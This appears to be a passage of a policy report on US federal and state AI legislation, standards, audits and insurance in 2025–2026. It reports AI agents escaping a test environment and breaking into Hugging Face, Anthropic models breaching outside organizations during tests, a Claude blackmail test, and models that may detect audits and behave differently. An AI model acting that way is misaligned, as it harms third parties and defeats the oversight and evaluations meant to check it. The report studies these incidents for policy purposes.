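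Catastrophic risk was not the main issue in the Senate's vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, argued that states were protecting "children, creators, and conservatives" while Congress failed to act, and that the federal system is supposed to let states try different approaches first. Nextgov's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Ed Markey, a Democrat who had worked on the amendment, also spoke of children and local communities. Bereaved parents had lobbied senators, among them a Florida mother who says a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Blackburn did not oppose preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, but she wanted Congress to pass its own protections for children and privacy first.

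The result still mattered a great deal for frontier models. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. Under Cruz's text, both states would have had to choose between those laws and federal money. State law was the main way the 2023 consensus became binding in the United States, and a coalition formed over child safety and states' rights kept that option open. The coalition may not stay together on other questions, because a senator who objects to stopping states from protecting children could easily accept a narrower bill that preempts only laws on catastrophic risk.

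Supporters of preemption tried again to add it to the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, and on 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a single national standard.

### Loss of control on the record in 2025

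Six days before the moratorium vote, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing, recorded in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip he said was from *The Matrix* to illustrate a rogue AI army. He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe", and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches human abilities) to be aligned with human values. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of such systems.

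Republicans raised the subject too. The blogger Zvi records in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Neal Dunn of Florida asked about a test in which Anthropic's Claude had attempted blackmail, and that Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about AI systems that do their own research and development. Most of the session was about beating China. The hearing is decent evidence that a few members of both parties knew the arguments about loss of control, but it gives little reason to think they meant to legislate.

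On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations.

1. Within 90 days, the Energy Department sets up a programme to test advanced systems, partly in classified conditions, with attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies.
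2. Every developer of such a system must take part. On request, it hands over the code, the training data, the weights and details of the training.
3. The department tests for loss of control, deception of the system's operators, use as a weapon by adversaries, and threats to critical infrastructure, among other dangers. It then gives the developer a report.
4. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary recommends a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The programme must also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalization.

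A developer that did not take part could not release its system, even as open source, and would owe at least $1 million for each day in violation. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million for the whole violation.

The Senate bill would ban a developer from releasing a model if the developer had not taken part in testing or had withheld information, but it sets no score that the model must reach. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) therefore overstated the bill in reporting that a model would have to meet required safety criteria before release. A company could lawfully release a model the day after receiving an alarming report on it. The bill's requirements are still far stricter than any CAISI can impose, because no developer could refuse the test or withhold the model's weights.

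The bill's definition of loss of control is very broad. It includes any behaviour contrary to a system's instructions, which would cover many ordinary software faults. It would also clearly cover agents that leave a test environment and attack another company, which may fall outside California's definition. But the bill uses the definition to decide what to test for and does not require developers to report incidents.

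The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. In June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938* (2025), still listed that referral as the bill's latest action. The bill had one sponsor from each party and no hearing, so it shows that some members of Congress took loss of control seriously in the middle of the 2025 retreat, but not that many did.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act had broader sponsorship and more modest aims. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties, and Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a version in the House. It would protect AI company employees from retaliation for reporting security flaws or violations. The idea had moved into a larger package by June 2026, and in late November it was still a possible concession in negotiations over preemption, according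 to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to form a steering committee on the future of AI, whose subjects include artificial general intelligence. This is closer to preparation than regulation, and the committee has no say over what developers release to the public. Lawmakers pass a defence authorization act every year, so sponsors use it to pass provisions that would never get a vote of their own. Such a provision is weaker evidence of support than a separate statute would be, because few members vote on a defence bill for the sake of one committee.

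### A bipartisan draft before the breach

On 4 June 2026, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

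Much of the draft's text on frontier models resembles California's law, including the revenue threshold for heavier duties, the definition of catastrophic risk, the duty to publish a safety framework and, according to Tech Times, the 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents. The draft goes further than California's law by requiring developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

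In return, states would lose the power to regulate how developers build AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general could still enforce the federal version. The transparency and audit duties would expire with the ban after three years, unless Congress renewed them.

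CAISI currently has no basis in statute. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the draft would also write the center into law and authorize $100 million a year for it for fiscal 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. A bipartisan task force in the previous Congress had recommended a statute, and Obernolte announced in January 2026 that he would propose one. CAISI would gain a regulatory role by certifying the auditors, but its own guidelines would stay voluntary.

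A statute would protect the center from some of what happened to it in 2025 and 2026. A commerce secretary could not close it, and a president would probably find it harder to move its work to the White House. The statute would do less to limit secrecy unless Congress also required publication. It would not guarantee funding either, because an authorization only permits later spending, and the committees that write the yearly budget may provide much less than the authorized amount.

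Groups that campaign for AI safety disagreed about the draft's contents but all opposed preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said the draft's protections were not enough to justify overriding the states. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption "a generational mistake", and his group had already begun advertising against it in Trahan's state. The groups had a practical reason for concern, because developers could hope that a three-year federal law would lapse, and the states would then have to rebuild what they had given up.

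The drafters then split the draft into separate bills, because a single bill might have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act and the argument over a floor

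The rules on severe risk went into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Their duties, which vary by size, would include publishing information about their models, writing plans for managing severe risks, reporting incidents and undergoing independent audits.

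The FRONTIER Act is better evidence of congressional interest before the breach than of a response to it, because its main parts were already in the June draft. Obernolte introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, on the same day Lieu and Moran introduced theirs on shutting down AI systems, so counting bills by date would make both look like responses.

Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The technology industry has long wanted a single set of rules. Its trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA, using its own assumptions, attributes to faster AI adoption. The count covers all AI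 bills, but very few states have passed laws on frontier models, so conflicting frontier rules are a much smaller burden than the 131 laws suggest.

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan released an outline that turned the clause into floor preemption, under which stricter state laws survive. If Congress adopted the 15-day deadline from the June draft and made federal law a ceiling, New York could not enforce its 72-hour deadline. Under a floor, New York would keep its deadline, and a state with no law would get the federal one. Companies would get less of the savings they want from a national standard with a floor than with a ceiling.

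Trahan's version would also require more reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues' summary of Politico's reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Her office had not published the full text by the end of November.

### After the breach, more members and few votes

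The incidents drew in members who had done little work on the subject, at first mostly through letters. On 15 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans asked House leaders to act on AI oversight, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. They cited METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack and wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". They wanted the House to consider bills including the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Mike Lawler. It would have the Federal Trade Commission set standards for what developers disclose about training data and algorithms, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*.

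The next day, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that Johnson instead cancelled Thursday's votes and sent members home a day early. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* quotes him as having said on television that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the industry to write the rules. In the Senate, Republicans blocked two AI safety bills the same month, when public alarm was at its height.

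The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus followed on 19 November. A caucus is a voluntary group of members and cannot subpoena anyone or advance a bill. This one plans to endorse legislation and bring together developers, experts and officials to brief members after a serious incident. Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists three chairs and 26 other founding members, in all 21 Democrats and eight Republicans. The founders cited the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic as their reason for acting.

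Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, finds the number of Republicans in the caucus notable because the White House opposed regulation. Three of the eight Republicans represent Utah, where the White House had tried earlier in the year to stop a Republican bill on frontier models. Joining a caucus carries little political risk, but slightly more when the president opposes it than when the party approves. Obernolte and Trahan both joined on the day Trahan published the outline that Obernolte had not accepted.

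### What the new majorities can do

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Incoming Democratic leaders have made clearer promises to investigate than to legislate. Lau and colleagues list promises of oversight covering AI companies, chip exports, data centers, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, would not rule out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

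A hearing before a hostile chairman may be more useful than the hearings of 2025, because a committee with subpoena power could get documents that OpenAI has not given to California. Passing a law is harder. Even if every Democratic senator supported Trahan's bill, she would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate, and then the president's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 31 more votes than the Democrats have in a full House and 11 more than they have in the Senate. Trahan can therefore pass a bill through the House without Obernolte, but she probably needs Republicans like him to make it law.

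Trump said in September that the government already had enough authority over AI companies, although his Super Intelligence Force has since considered mandatory incident reports. A narrow reporting law may have better prospects than audits or minimum federal standards. Restrictions on chip sales to China have better prospects still, because Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding them to the fiscal 2027 defence authorization act. They could slow China's AI development, but they would not require American developers to test their systems.

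### Whether interest lasted through 2025

There are no complete counts of federal hearings or bills on severe AI risk. Committees held at least seven hearings on AI between April 2025 and the July 2026 breach, mostly on subjects other than severe risk. On consecutive days in April 2025, House members discussed the Chinese company DeepSeek (Hendrix and Lennett, *Transcript*, 2025) and the supply of energy for AI (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Converting Energy into Intelligence*, 2025). Cruz's Senate hearing followed in May. The House held hearings on the government's own use of AI on 5 June (House Oversight Committee, *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), on China later that month, and on AI's future in September (U.S. House of Representatives, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). On 4 June 2026, the day of the Great American AI Act draft, a Homeland Security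 subcommittee held a hearing on frontier models and cybersecurity (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026).

The count of seven hearings is a minimum, so it can't show whether hearings became more frequent. The dates do show that Congress was paying attention to severe risk before the breach. Members raised loss of control in June 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote a bill about it in September, Obernolte took up CAISI's legal status in January 2026, and a bipartisan draft with mandatory audits appeared in June.

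But the group was small. Six members put their names to the June draft, while 29 launched the caucus in November. Four of the six joined the caucus, as did Moran, who had asked about AI research at the China hearing. Perhaps a dozen members seem to have stayed interested throughout, and interest seems to have spread after July. This fits the revival reading for Congress as a whole, though that reading wouldn't lead us to expect that bills were already written when the incidents occurred.

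| Measure | Sponsors | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Cruz (R) | Senate struck it, 99 to 1 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, 2025 | Grassley (R), with cosponsors from both parties | Not enacted |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | In committee, no action by June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | Three Republicans, three Democrats | Split up; eleven bills left committee, none had reached the floor by mid-September |
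| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Obernolte (R), with Trahan (D), Franklin (R) and others | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Bill on shutting down AI systems, 2026 | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Introduced |
| Steering committee on the future of AI, 2025 | Part of the defence authorization act | Law |

Andrews notes in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that by July 2025 Congress had taken up little on AI beyond sexually explicit deepfakes. Its law on that subject has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The defence provision came later and deals with the military's own planning. By early December 2026 no federal statute required a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, report an incident or accept an outside test, and none established CAISI in law. Any bill that has not passed expires when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and its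 sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

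## What standards, audits and insurance show

A bank can ask its AI supplier for proof of good risk management even if none of those bills passes. A standards body writes down what good practice is, and an auditor checks a company against it and issues a certificate. A customer may then want the certificate before signing a contract, or an insurer before offering cover. A court may look for it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. Once customers expect the certificate, a supplier that drops the practice loses business, whoever is in government. This is close to Patashnik's account of reforms that last, because the supplier, the auditor and the customer have all organized their work around the practice.

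Organizations already certify their information security management against an international standard, ISO/IEC 27001. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counts 96,709 certificates covering 179,877 sites.

Customers mostly ask about harms that would fall on them. A bank wants to know that an AI agent won't leak account data. It has much less reason to pay for evidence that the underlying model couldn't help someone make a pathogen, because other people would bear nearly all of that harm. The market should therefore sustain ordinary risk management fairly well, but it should sustain precautions against severe risk only where a law or the threat of a lawsuit gives someone a reason to ask for them.

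### A certificate for the process

The closest AI counterpart to the security standard is ISO/IEC 42001. EVS, the Estonian standards body, describes it as the first international standard for AI management systems (*ISO/IEC 42001*). KPMG (2025) defines such a system as the policies, processes and controls for how an organization designs, develops, deploys and uses AI. These establish who is responsible for an AI system, how staff identify risks, and how they monitor the system once it is in use.

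The certificate therefore covers how a company manages AI, and a company can manage a dangerous model in a well-documented way. AI CERTs, a certification vendor, lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS among the certificate holders. Anthropic's models breached three outside organizations during tests. That doesn't show that Anthropic's auditors made a mistake, since nobody had asked them to certify that a model would stay inside its test environment.

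AI CERTs reports that cloud customers now ask for proof of compliance when they take on a supplier, the step that matters most for durability. It also reports that auditors have more work than they can easily handle. As a vendor, AI CERTs has an interest in describing demand this way, and it gives no total. Global STD's summary of the 2024 survey covers sixteen standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001.

Even the official counts can be incomplete. The number of certificates for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, rose 76%, from 837,978 in the 2023 survey to 1,474,118 in the 2024 survey. Much of the increase probably came from better reporting, since new certificates could hardly explain so large a rise in one year. From 2025, ISO takes its figures from a global database of accredited certificates, which will still miss any that certification bodies don't upload.

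There is better evidence that the system around the certificate kept growing during the 2025 retreat. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out the competence needed by bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). This suggests that ISO expected the audits to continue. Still, most future certificates will probably concern ordinary business software, because one in five EU enterprises used AI in 2025, according to EVS, while only a handful of companies worldwide train frontier models.

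### NIST's framework, still in its first version

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, ten months before the Bletchley summit. The framework is voluntary and has no certificate of its own. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a note about the cuts that the Action Plan called for. Almost a year after the plan, NIST was still revising the framework, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, and companies could keep using version 1.0.

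In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a new profile of the framework, "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure". A profile is a version of the framework for one kind of user. The same year, NIST's consortium dropped trustworthy AI from its list of wanted expertise, so the 2023 vocabulary has lasted longer in some parts of the agency than in others. Biden had wanted to make at least some of this guidance mandatory for infrastructure operators, but the new profile will be voluntary.

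A related project, a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, is for organizations that build AI as well as those that only use it, according to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. NIST is also adapting its existing catalogue of security controls to AI systems. After Trump's order on terminology, NIST renamed the profile the *Cyber SI Profile* but seems to have kept its advice. The profile now advises organizations "regardless of where they are on their SI journey".

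CAISI's work on agents is more relevant to severe risk. In January 2026 it asked the public how to measure and improve the security of AI agents, and ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) gave possible effects on public safety as one reason for the request. On 17 February CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three parts: helping industry write standards for agents and lead in international standards bodies, supporting open protocols that let agents work together, and researching agents' security and identity. NIST justified the initiative as a way to speed adoption and cement American dominance.

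A customer's interests and the public's overlap more than usual here. A bank needs to know which agent is acting on its systems, on whose authority, and what it may access. The agents that left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face also acted without authorization. A good standard for limiting and tracing an agent's access would help with both problems, and banks would have a commercial reason to ask for it. CAISI began this work five months before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so it cannot have been responding to the incidents.

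The initiative relies on voluntary guidelines and industry-led standards, as NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* explains, and it is unclear whether anyone will demand compliance. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to take part early because such standards might later influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions. This is a forecast from a firm that advises clients, but voluntary standards usually do gain force this way. For example, if bank examiners started asking about agent standards, the standards would become compulsory in practice without a vote in Congress.

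### Europe's late standards

European law connects standards to regulation more directly. After the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC publish a standard for the AI Act, the European Commission checks whether it reflects the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission can cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Following a standard is optional, but a company that doesn't must prove compliance some other way.

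CEN and CENELEC missed an autumn 2025 deadline for the AI Act's standards and then aimed for the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* (2026). Smith, who writes about AI standardization, blames the complexity of the task, the bodies' limited resources, and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. Some of the act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work.

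In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final formal vote on a draft if the earlier consultation went well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary, and says the next version will deal with comments from the consultation. Small groups were also to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Someone had already complained to the European Ombudsman in a case that touched on the committee's transparency and mix of experts. These are real drawbacks, since a standard's authority depends partly on who had a say in it.

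The first standard, EN 18286, arrived in July 2026. It sets out how providers of high-risk AI systems should run the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. The standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are to follow.

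By then the delay had weakened the law. Industry groups argued that companies could not comply with rules whose technical details didn't exist. Legislators largely agreed, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards, along with late national arrangements for enforcement and assessment, as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The National Law Review gives the new dates for the high-risk duties as December 2027 and August 2028. A law that depends on standards can therefore stall without being repealed, and a company that dislikes the law has little reason to hurry the drafting of those standards.

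None of this covers frontier models as such. The Commission has put off standards for general-purpose models until it has seen how the Code of Practice works, and Bertuzzi (2025) warned in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030. There is a decent argument for waiting, because a standard written in 2025 would have missed most of the lessons from the agent incidents. But waiting leaves Europe without a standard for developers whose models might cause a catastrophe, though it has a finished one for makers of hiring software.

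### Who audits frontier developers, and what they can see

Standards need auditors, who were scarce. In September 2025, seven months after taking "safety" out of the name of its AI institute, the British government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, its term for outside checks on AI systems. The roadmap focused on building a profession, starting with a code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, and offered £11 million for new methods. It covers AI across the economy, though, and a consultant who can check a recruitment tool for errors may not know how to test a frontier model for hacking ability.

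The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American nonprofit, focuses on audits of frontier AI developers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched it in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies shouldn't evaluate their own work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that tries to make such audits effective and universal. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*.

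*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published alongside the launch, defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, with access to non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AAL) so that readers can tell how much an audit could have found.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | How far the conclusion goes |
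|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Several versions of a model through its programming interface, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | No glaring problem in one system, if the company's statements are true |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internal signals, logs, computing records, past incidents, staff across departments | Covers company practices as well as systems |
| AAL-3 | Years | The full model, internal safety communications, anything else that worries the auditor | High confidence about the whole company |
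| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this plus hardware and unannounced inspections, by several independent teams | Rules out significant deception by the company |

In January 2026 they thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to become feasible by the middle of that year, with investment, and thought the highest might be possible in late 2027. The late 2027 date looks optimistic, because developers would first have to build and accept tools for proving what a computing cluster has been doing.

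The case Brundage and colleagues made for auditing whole companies looks stronger after the summer of 2026. They warned that an accurate audit of one product can still mislead people about the company, because developers also run internal research models, preview versions for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions. After months of examining OpenAI's public products, an auditor could have reported no problems with them in June 2026, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran partly on an unreleased model, with reduced refusals, during a test.

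In practice, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the same access as any paying customer. The exceptions were the British and American institutes and a few private bodies, chiefly METR and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. Even they worked mostly through a programming interface, for a few weeks at most. In some pilots they could also read a model's reasoning, use a version without safeguards, or interview a staff member. Few if any saw training data or a model's internal workings. Testers sometimes found that a developer had changed the model partway through testing, which could invalidate the earlier results. Companies also often wouldn't promise not to train on the test questions.

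A few reviews had gone somewhat further by then. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later attack on the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents went beyond testing a product, but it lasted three weeks, and AAL-2 requires months. The White House Accord requires six companies to hire auditors but doesn't specify an audit level. When a company announces that it has hired an auditor, outsiders won't know from the announcement alone whether the auditor is allowed to read internal logs or only a presentation.

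There may also be too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized bodies employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI, many of them in government. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must arrange independent evaluations only if they can find qualified assessors, so a shortage can excuse a company from an outside check. Illinois's yearly audits will add to demand from 2028, and if the supply of good auditors doesn't grow, companies will probably hire whoever is available.

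Deception is a harder problem than scarcity. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss it as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. A developer could do the same by giving auditors a better-behaved version of its model. A frontier model might also recognize a test and behave differently without anyone at the company intending it. In either case, lower-level audits can catch honest mistakes but depend too heavily on what the company chooses to show.

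### When the audited company pays

A company that pays its own auditor can replace one it finds too strict. Even without a threat, an auditor who hopes for next year's contract may interpret a doubtful result in the company's favor, and a stricter auditor may lose business to a more lenient one. Unpaid evaluators face the same pressure when they depend on the company for access, because if they publish an embarrassing finding, they may not get to test the next model.

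The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001 and also worked for it as a consultant. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit would have put the consulting fee at risk too. Andersen was also checking some work it had helped to design. The United States later limited the consulting that auditors can do for companies they audit, but companies still pay their auditors, and inspectors still find audits that complete the required checks but miss larger problems.

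Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a pool of money run by a regulator, and an industry-wide levy. They don't yet recommend any of them because evidence of how well they work is limited. New York offers a partial model because developers must fund the office that administers its law and cannot choose a different one. A state could use a similar fund to pay auditors and assign them to companies, so that auditors would not depend on fees from the companies they audit and companies could not shop for a lenient auditor. This would do little to improve auditors' access unless a law also required developers to grant it.

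Insurers are attractive candidates to pay for audits because they lose money if the auditor is wrong. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up built on this idea, wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, reliability and data protection among other subjects, and offers insurance for agents that pass an audit. This combination of standard, audit and insurance is the most complete private version of the mechanism so far. The company gains from selling more certificates as well as from avoiding claims, so its standard will be credible only if the claims are large enough to cause it serious losses. The company is also one of AVERI's donors, and two of its staff helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues that insurers are natural buyers of audits, a conclusion that would benefit the company.

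### What an insurer can price

Some insurers have instead moved away from covering AI risks. From January 2026, American insurers could use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies, which cover businesses for injury and damage to others. The exclusions are optional, so their existence doesn't show how many policies contain them. Specialist insurers do sell AI cover. Munich Re, for instance, insures companies against AI systems that perform worse than promised.

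An exclusion can strengthen the mechanism or weaken it. A business that loses AI cover from its general policy may buy a separate one, and the insurer may then require an audit first. If no insurer offers a separate policy at an affordable price, the business carries the risk itself and no insurer asks for an audit. The outcome depends a good deal on the kind of loss, as three cases with invented numbers illustrate.

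| | Separate small errors | One shared flaw | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what the policy covers | 1,000 firms with AI agents | The same 1,000 firms | One frontier developer |
| Chance in a year | 10% for each firm, independently | 10% that all are hit together | 0.1% |
| Loss | $50,000 per firm hit | $50 million in total | $100 billion |
| Average yearly loss | $5 million | $5 million | $100 million |

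In the first case the insurer expects about 100 claims a year. If it charges each firm $6,500, it collects $6.5 million and can pay 130 claims. Claims would exceed that number only about once in a thousand years. After one year the insurer also has a fair estimate of the true claim rate, and it can offer certified firms a discount if they make fewer claims. Premiums work well in this case and would reward good practice without political support.

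The average loss in the second case is the same, but the insurer pays either nothing or $50 million, nearly eight times what it collected. This could happen if all the firms' agents ran on one frontier model with a flaw nobody had noticed. Certifying each firm's own procedures would barely help. The insurer can survive by holding more capital, buying insurance of its own, or limiting how many customers depend on one model, but each of these makes cover more expensive.

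The catastrophe is harder to price because nobody knows that its yearly chance is 0.1%. If one expert says 1% and another says 0.01%, the fair yearly premium is $1 billion by the first estimate and $10 million by the second. Ten years without a catastrophe wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the probability of that is about 90% if the first expert is right and 99.9% if the second is.

Even an insurer that knew the annual chance of a $100 billion catastrophe was 0.1% could not safely cover the full loss. After fifty years of premiums at $100 million a year, it would have only $5 billion, before interest. It would therefore cap its payout, perhaps at $500 million, and the cap would remove most of the safety incentive that insurance can provide. Suppose a safeguard costs the developer $20 million a year and halves the chance of catastrophe. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm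 a year but save the insurer only $250,000, and no insurer would offer a bigger discount than that.

A developer already has reason to avoid a disaster that would bankrupt it, and its insurance premium adds almost no further incentive. A legislature could change this somewhat by making developers liable for more harm and requiring them to carry more insurance, perhaps with the state paying for losses above some limit. The demand for safety would then come from the law rather than the market, so it would again depend on political support.

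## The International AI Safety Report since 2025

At the Bletchley summit, governments ordered a scientific review of what researchers know about advanced AI and where the evidence is lacking. This became the International AI Safety Report. Two full editions and two shorter updates appeared between January 2025 and February 2026, while much of the political support for AI safety was disappearing, and the series has kept "safety" in its title.

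### Who writes it and who pays

Yoshua Bengio has chaired the report from the start. More than thirty writers, mostly from universities, think tanks and nonprofits, put together the second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

1. The writers draft their parts, and outside specialists comment on early versions.
2. A complete draft goes to an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organizations nominate. A group of senior researchers, eighteen companies and about thirty civil society groups also commented on the second edition.
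3. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility for the text.

No government can veto a finding in the report, whereas the member governments of the UN's climate panel approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI commented on the report, which gave developers some influence over an assessment of their own products, but they could not veto findings either.

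The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. This rule probably helps explain why governments as different as China's, Ukraine's and Saudi Arabia's all nominate advisers, since none has to defend a policy it dislikes. It also lets ministers praise the report without acting on it. Bengio gives his own opinions separately. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said the slow progress of safeguards "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Speaking only as a researcher, he added that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest.

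UK AISI still houses the secretariat, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026). The second edition lists nine secretariat staff at UK AISI and five at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, so Britain presumably pays a good part of the cost. UK AISI has a budget until 2029/30, which gives the report some security, but a future British government could stop commissioning it.

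### What changed between the editions

The figures below for the first edition come from *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of that edition. The second edition's length comes from Transformer.

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Contributors | 96 experts | Over 100 experts |
| Who nominated advisers | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
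| United States | Backed it | Declined to back it |
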